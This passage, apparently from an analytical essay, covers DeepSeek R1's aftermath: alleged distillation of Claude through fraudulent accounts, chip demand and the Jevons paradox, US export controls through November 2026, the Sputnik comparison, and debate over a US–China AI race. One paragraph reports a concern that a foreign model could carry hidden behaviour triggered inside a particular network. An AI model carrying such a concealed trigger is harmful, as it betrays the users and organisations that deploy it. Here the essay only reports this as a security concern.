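Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, according to Denain and Wu, which leaves roughly three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Anthropic also called distillation a legitimate and widely used method; its complaint was about false accounts and broken terms of service. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused China-based groups of distillation on an industrial scale. In a memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that the resulting products could appear to match American ones on selected tests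 at a fraction of the cost.

None of this establishes how DeepSeek made R1. The companies' evidence is their own account records, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic's evidence is about Claude rather than o1. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and cited DeepSeek's own paper as evidence that it had used external data. But the paper attributes R1's reasoning examples to an earlier stage of R1 itself. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was less to copy.

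In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek admits only that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies adding such material on purpose, but that denial covers the main training on text and may not cover the later tuning. Nobody has publicly shown how much difference the material made. The joke about the ex-girlfriends on DeepSeek's staff page was a guess, and the evidence still neither confirms nor rules it out.

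### Fewer chips, or more?

The investors who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January reasoned that companies would buy fewer chips. If DeepSeek could make a model this good without billions of dollars' worth of chips, TechSpot asked, what would stop everyone else from doing the same?

The standard reply was the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile in more places. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the paradox on social media around the time of the crash.

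Whether it applies depends on how strongly demand responds. Suppose a task takes 10 chip hours at $2 an hour, and customers want 100 such tasks. They use 1,000 chip hours and spend $2,000. A better method then cuts the task to one chip hour. If customers now order 500 tasks, they use 500 chip hours and spend $1,000, and the investors were right to sell. If they order 2,000 tasks, they use 2,000 chip hours and spend $4,000. A tenfold gain in efficiency raises total use only if demand grows more than tenfold.

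Amodei made a related argument that doesn't depend on gaining more customers. He wrote that when training becomes more efficient, AI companies train a better model for the same money, because better models are worth so much more. If a method doubles what each dollar of training buys, a company that planned to spend $100 million will still spend it, and probably more the next year. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Patel and colleagues thought the Jevons argument was "overhyped" but closer to the truth than the investors' argument, and pointed out that the price of renting H100s had already risen in response to DeepSeek's models.

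Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. A year later, investors sold chip shares again when Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that began at the end of July, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% coming from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

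The prediction that cheap Chinese models would soon shrink the market for Nvidia's chips was therefore wrong, at least over these 22 months. That doesn't prove the Jevons account, because sales might have doubled anyway as rival companies raced to build data centres or as newer kinds of AI used more computing for each request. Revenue also depends on prices, not just the number of chips sold, and customers buy chips for work they expect but don't yet have. Showing a Jevons effect would require estimating how many chips companies would have bought if training and running models had stayed expensive, which nobody can observe.

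### What R1 meant for export controls

Critics of the export controls argued that R1 showed they were futile or even counterproductive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the crash, argues that the controls may have been speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently, while costing American companies sales.

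V3's design gives this some support. The model is divided into many specialised parts, which sat on different chips during training, so the chips had to exchange data constantly. The H800's handicap was its slow links between chips. Epoch AI calculated that one of the several transfers required would have taken over 11 days in total if done naively over the slower network between servers. All of them together could easily have taken longer than the whole run's 55 days. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating, and they placed parts that worked together near each other.

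Amodei disagreed that scarcity had driven the innovation. He estimated that DeepSeek had a third to half as many chips as the big American companies, and he credited its innovations to very talented engineers. He also denied that R1 showed the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had H800s, which it had probably bought before the United States banned them in October 2023, H20s, which were still legal, and some H100s, which must have been smuggled. He argued that DeepSeek would have had only H100s if the controls had done nothing. The controls were meant to keep China from obtaining the millions of chips he expected the most powerful systems to need by 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but were unlikely to hide $100 billion.

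The most telling evidence for this side comes from DeepSeek's own founder, Liang Wenfeng. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The paper itself takes a position between the two camps, concluding that controls can't completely stop a country from building models close to the best. A Chinese model some months behind the leaders fits both this view and Amodei's, so R1 alone could not settle the dispute.

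In its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models. It also said that the company reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were restricted at the time of the report. Those chips might have been legal when DeepSeek bought them, so this is weaker evidence of smuggling than it sounds. The committee wanted tighter controls, whereas the critics drew the opposite lesson from the same model.

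A later estimate suggests that restricted chips have reached China in numbers Amodei had thought would be physically difficult to smuggle. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about a million chips.

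### The rules in late 2026

The US government changed its policy on chip exports several times after R1. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200, on condition that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

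Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Kessler had himself pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By July Beijing was restricting imports too. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

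Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy, through foreign data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed this route by treating remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. AIAIAI.FYI dates the rule to 19 November, while Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) gives 16 November as its date of issue; the later date may be when it took effect. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off their Chinese customers.

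On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200s in China. The government had not ordered this. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes board member Harvey Jones on how "national security dynamics" were changing Nvidia's market. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond to the new rule by training their models at home and running them in foreign data centres.

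## Does the Sputnik comparison hold, and what has it done to talk of a US–China race?

Comparing R1 to Sputnik implies that it came as a surprise, that China had moved ahead, that the advance was military, that its methods were secret and that the United States would mobilise in response. Only the surprise fits R1 well, though people who defended the comparison in early 2025 were often making a different point.

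### The case for the comparison

The columnist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, called the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". Few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more technologically advanced than America's. R1, by contrast, came from a private company working cheaply, despite years of American chip bans, in what Zakaria considered the most important technology of the future. He admitted he didn't know the model's real cost, or whether DeepSeek had needed American models or quiet help from the Chinese government.

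After Andreessen's post, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, in which Rampell (2025), a partner there, argued that the analogy "probably understates" the event. Rampell reasoned that software can reach every phone at once, while a rocket that explodes takes a year to replace. He also argued that the space race was mainly about weapons, but AI could become the "brain layer for everything", including the answers people get about history and politics. He added that whoever trains a model can tilt those answers in ways that are hard to detect. A week later, the firm's podcast *DeepSeek: America's Sputnik Moment for AI?* (2025) discussed how company founders, researchers and policymakers should act if the comparison was right.

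Rampell's own answer was "low regulatory burdens", and he praised Trump for throwing out President Biden's executive orders on AI. Critics say that Andreessen Horowitz gains from this kind of alarm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates friendly to the AI industry. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, became a White House adviser on AI.

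That is a good reason to check the firm's claims, though people who want lighter regulation may still be right that China is catching up. The firm also has some reason not to raise alarm, since the startups it funds can build on free models from any country. A better objection to Rampell's essay is that its conclusion didn't depend on R1. The firm already wanted lighter regulation when the United States seemed comfortably ahead, and still wanted it when the lead seemed gone.

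### How R1 compares with the satellite

R1 did catch the US government unprepared. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune the day after the crash, thought the Trump administration had been as "blindsided" as investors. In written testimony for an April 2025 House subcommittee hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek had published its research and that its use of American chips was no secret. Fist blamed the surprise on a shortage of government staff able to judge foreign models "before they become headline events". He said Washington had made the same mistake in 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an unexpectedly advanced Chinese chip.

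Sputnik, however, did something no country had done before, while R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, so China had not moved ahead. Fist told Congress that DeepSeek's most impressive work was "about eight months behind the state of the art". He based that estimate on a comparison of V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it probably overstates the gap for R1.

In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts reserved the phrase "Sputnik moment" for China surpassing the United States in AI. He thought this unlikely in the medium term, because Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could now copy the improvements and run them on more chips. He described two ways it might still happen. In one, Chinese companies would put cheap models to work across the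 economy while American companies chased ever larger systems, and Americans would slowly realise they had chosen the wrong path. In the other, Chinese scientists would succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain.

By the end of 2026 Chinese models were still behind the best American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a similar gap for Chinese models. On these measures, China leads only among open-weight models.

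R1 looks less important in hindsight if it is judged by its usefulness, which test scores don't show. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote for SemiAnalysis that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but they thought two Chinese models of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, could by contrast do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that America's bet on the most advanced models "could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative". This resembles the slow realisation Roberts described and is quite unlike the shock of a launch.

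The military parallel is weak too. Sputnik raised fears of Soviet missiles, whereas R1 demonstrated no weapon. Fist argued that China's civilian and military sectors are closely tied, and that a model could contain hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as inside an American company's network. He expected this to matter more once AI systems worked on their own. But he conceded that Chinese models were probably not an acute threat to national security if people used them only as chatbots. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, went much further in February 2025, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes the remark as an example of how heated the talk had become.

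The comparison fails most clearly on secrecy. The Soviets kept their rocket technology secret, while DeepSeek gave its model away and explained how it had made it. Fist added that Sputnik was a product of Soviet technology, whereas DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips and the transformer, a basic model design that came from Google.

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued on X that R1 was a "Google moment" rather than a Sputnik moment. Google's 2004 filing to sell shares to the public revealed that it had built enormous computing power out of cheap, ordinary machines. Others could learn from that method, as they could from DeepSeek's paper, whereas the Soviets had shown only that a satellite was possible. If Wong is right, R1 helped American companies as well as hurting them. But a company that publishes its methods can still take customers from its rivals.

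Wong also thought that people had overreacted because the model was Chinese. Malik agreed in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2025), writing that the analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. He argued that people would have celebrated R1 without the global tumult if researchers at an American university had made it. In his view, R1 mainly damaged the image of AI as precious and almost magical, which had helped companies attract billions of dollars. Chinese origin can't be the whole explanation, because hardly anyone outside the field noticed V3 a month earlier, though it was also Chinese and just as cheap.

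The US response to R1 also differed from its response to Sputnik in 1957. The economist Alex Tabarrok notes in Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* that the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, tripled within a year of Sputnik. After R1, Trump proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 56% and that of the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40%, though Congress has the final say on spending. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, criticised the administration's cuts to science agencies in a discussion of DeepSeek, according to TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek*.

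Tabarrok acknowledged that private money might make up some of the difference, since the big technology companies spent over $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the federal government. If that counts as mobilisation, companies led it and had started before R1. Trump announced Stargate, the largest plan, several days before the crash. The government mostly tried to remove obstacles. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, called for fewer regulations and faster approval of data centres.

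### Trump, Schumer and the measures that name DeepSeek

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call". On the day of the crash, he told House Republicans that it should make American industries "laser-focused on competing to win", according to The Hill's *Trump*. In the same speech, he said R1 could be "very much a positive development" because companies might get the same result for less money. Both The Hill and the German broadcaster DW led their reports with the warning.

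Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated Andreessen's phrase that same day. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his remarks as printed in the Congressional Record, Schumer (2025) spoke of "today's announcement from China", though R1 was already a week old. In a longer version, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he called DeepSeek's news an "inflection point" like Sputnik. He also said that the app had topped Apple's chart "within hours", although it had been available in the US for more than two weeks. Both timings made a gradual rise in attention sound more sudden, like Sputnik's launch.

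Schumer warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere", and that China must not be first to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people). He wanted bipartisan investment and legislation. David Sacks said R1 proved that Trump "was right to rescind" Biden's main executive order on AI. But Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have been the reason. Schumer later invoked the race with China in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, where he attacked the president for letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

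The clearest official measures that name DeepSeek are narrow and concern the use of its products. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an Australian security direction on the company's "products, applications, and web services", issued on 4 February 2025, and a warning about some of them from the Czech cyber security agency. Australian public servants had to delete DeepSeek from government devices, according to Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI*. Governments might well have taken these steps even if nobody had mentioned Sputnik, because they concern the safety of official data. In the United States, the House Select Committee used DeepSeek as its main evidence for tighter chip controls, but its report has no legal force.

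Monash Lens argues that the first metaphors for a new technology can shape later policy. For example, after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, fears of human cloning soon led many governments to ban it. The evidence for a similar effect here is thinner. The chip controls, Stargate and the end of Biden's order all came before Andreessen's post, though the post gave supporters of those policies a new argument for them.

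### One chip, four readings

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) is the most direct study of how people used DeepSeek in talk of a race. Liu and Widder compared four sets of texts from the months after R1's release: US government documents, articles on Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), posts on Reddit, and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each of their three themes ties a political story to a physical object, with sovereignty tied to the chip, scale to the data centre, and openness to the file of model weights. For each set of texts, they identified the dominant way of describing each object.

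US government documents, Xinhuanet, Zhihu and Reddit each treated the H800 chip differently. The US documents presented it as a gap in export controls. The House Select Committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet treated the H800 as proof that the controls had failed. One of its articles called American restrictions an attempt to "strangle" Chinese industry and said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that the restrictions could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users mostly connected the chip with Nvidia's share price.

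Liu and Widder argue more broadly that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", because talk of a race helps to create the evidence for it. American officials said that China was a rival in AI and restricted chip sales. Nvidia then made the weaker H800, DeepSeek built a good model with it, and officials cited that model as a reason for more controls. They see the same pattern in data centres. People fund them because they believe that better AI needs ever more computing power, and then cite the data centres as evidence that the belief was right.

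The H800 events fit their account, but they would also fit a real race, in which a country restricts a rival, the rival finds a way around the restrictions, and the country tightens them. The loop therefore makes new controls poor evidence of a race, but it doesn't rule one out. The four labels also simplify, since each names only the dominant view in its set of texts. People who discuss AI chips on Reddit or Zhihu are also hardly typical of the American or Chinese public.

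### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that the idea of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of this story are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West", often by people who stand to profit through investments or lighter regulation. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly between American companies.

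The Transformer article, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote, traces the story of a US–China AI race back to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. On 21 January 2025, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Andreessen's post gave people a vivid example of a race they were already being told about.

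Chinese policy gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument some support. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and aims to spread AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards AGI. Beijing also hasn't made a concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, on getting people to use AI and on building it into physical products.

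DeepSeek is an exception because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, does talk about AGI. But wanting to build AGI is different from wanting China to beat America to it. Viola Zhou, who reports on Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told CJR, an American journalism magazine, that DeepSeek's researchers seemed to see R1 as a scientific breakthrough to share with other researchers, including Americans. In September 2026, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would carry on without him. The rivals he named were Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the translation of his post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

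Others think the competition between the two countries is real and don't rely on the Sputnik analogy to argue it. Fist called the analogy "technically misleading" in the same testimony in which he urged the United States to outmanoeuvre China "in a race for AI superiority". Chinese state media also talk about who is ahead. Liu and Widder cite a Xinhua article that celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead, with the United States following, which counts against the idea that only Westerners talk this way.

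Much of this disagreement is about what the race is for. Companies in both countries clearly compete for users, and both governments want an advantage. There is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-scale programme to reach AGI first, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that such a race was under way. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They fear that if the US raced to build it, China would respond by doing the same, and both would be pushed to neglect safety.

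One remark at a conference in Shanghai offers a little direct evidence that race talk does this kind of damage. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. But race talk hasn't ruled out diplomacy, since Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026.

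### "DeepSeek moment" as a label of its own

By 2026 people were applying the phrase "DeepSeek moment" to other models. *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times on 29 June 2026, used it for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GLM-5.2 had come second on Code Arena, a test in which users compare programs without knowing which model wrote them, and it cost about a sixth as much as comparable American models. The article says the phrase borrows its logic from "Sputnik moment", and defines it as a Chinese team with limited resources building a model good enough to upset assumptions about the gap with the United States.

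Two weeks later another official outlet, People's Daily Online, rejected that connection. Its *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) treats "Sputnik moment" as a Cold War phrase that casts every Chinese success as a threat. It defines the DeepSeek moment as a label for China's "transformative, cost-effective technological breakthroughs", and traces it to an ancient tradition of harmony and shared benefit. Both articles argue against American chip restrictions, though they disagree about the analogy.

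The essay offers little evidence about DeepSeek. It relies on Xi's statements about technology and peace, and the dated ones are from 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed. Its opening list of China's technological breakthroughs also includes hypersonic systems, which are best known for their use in missiles.
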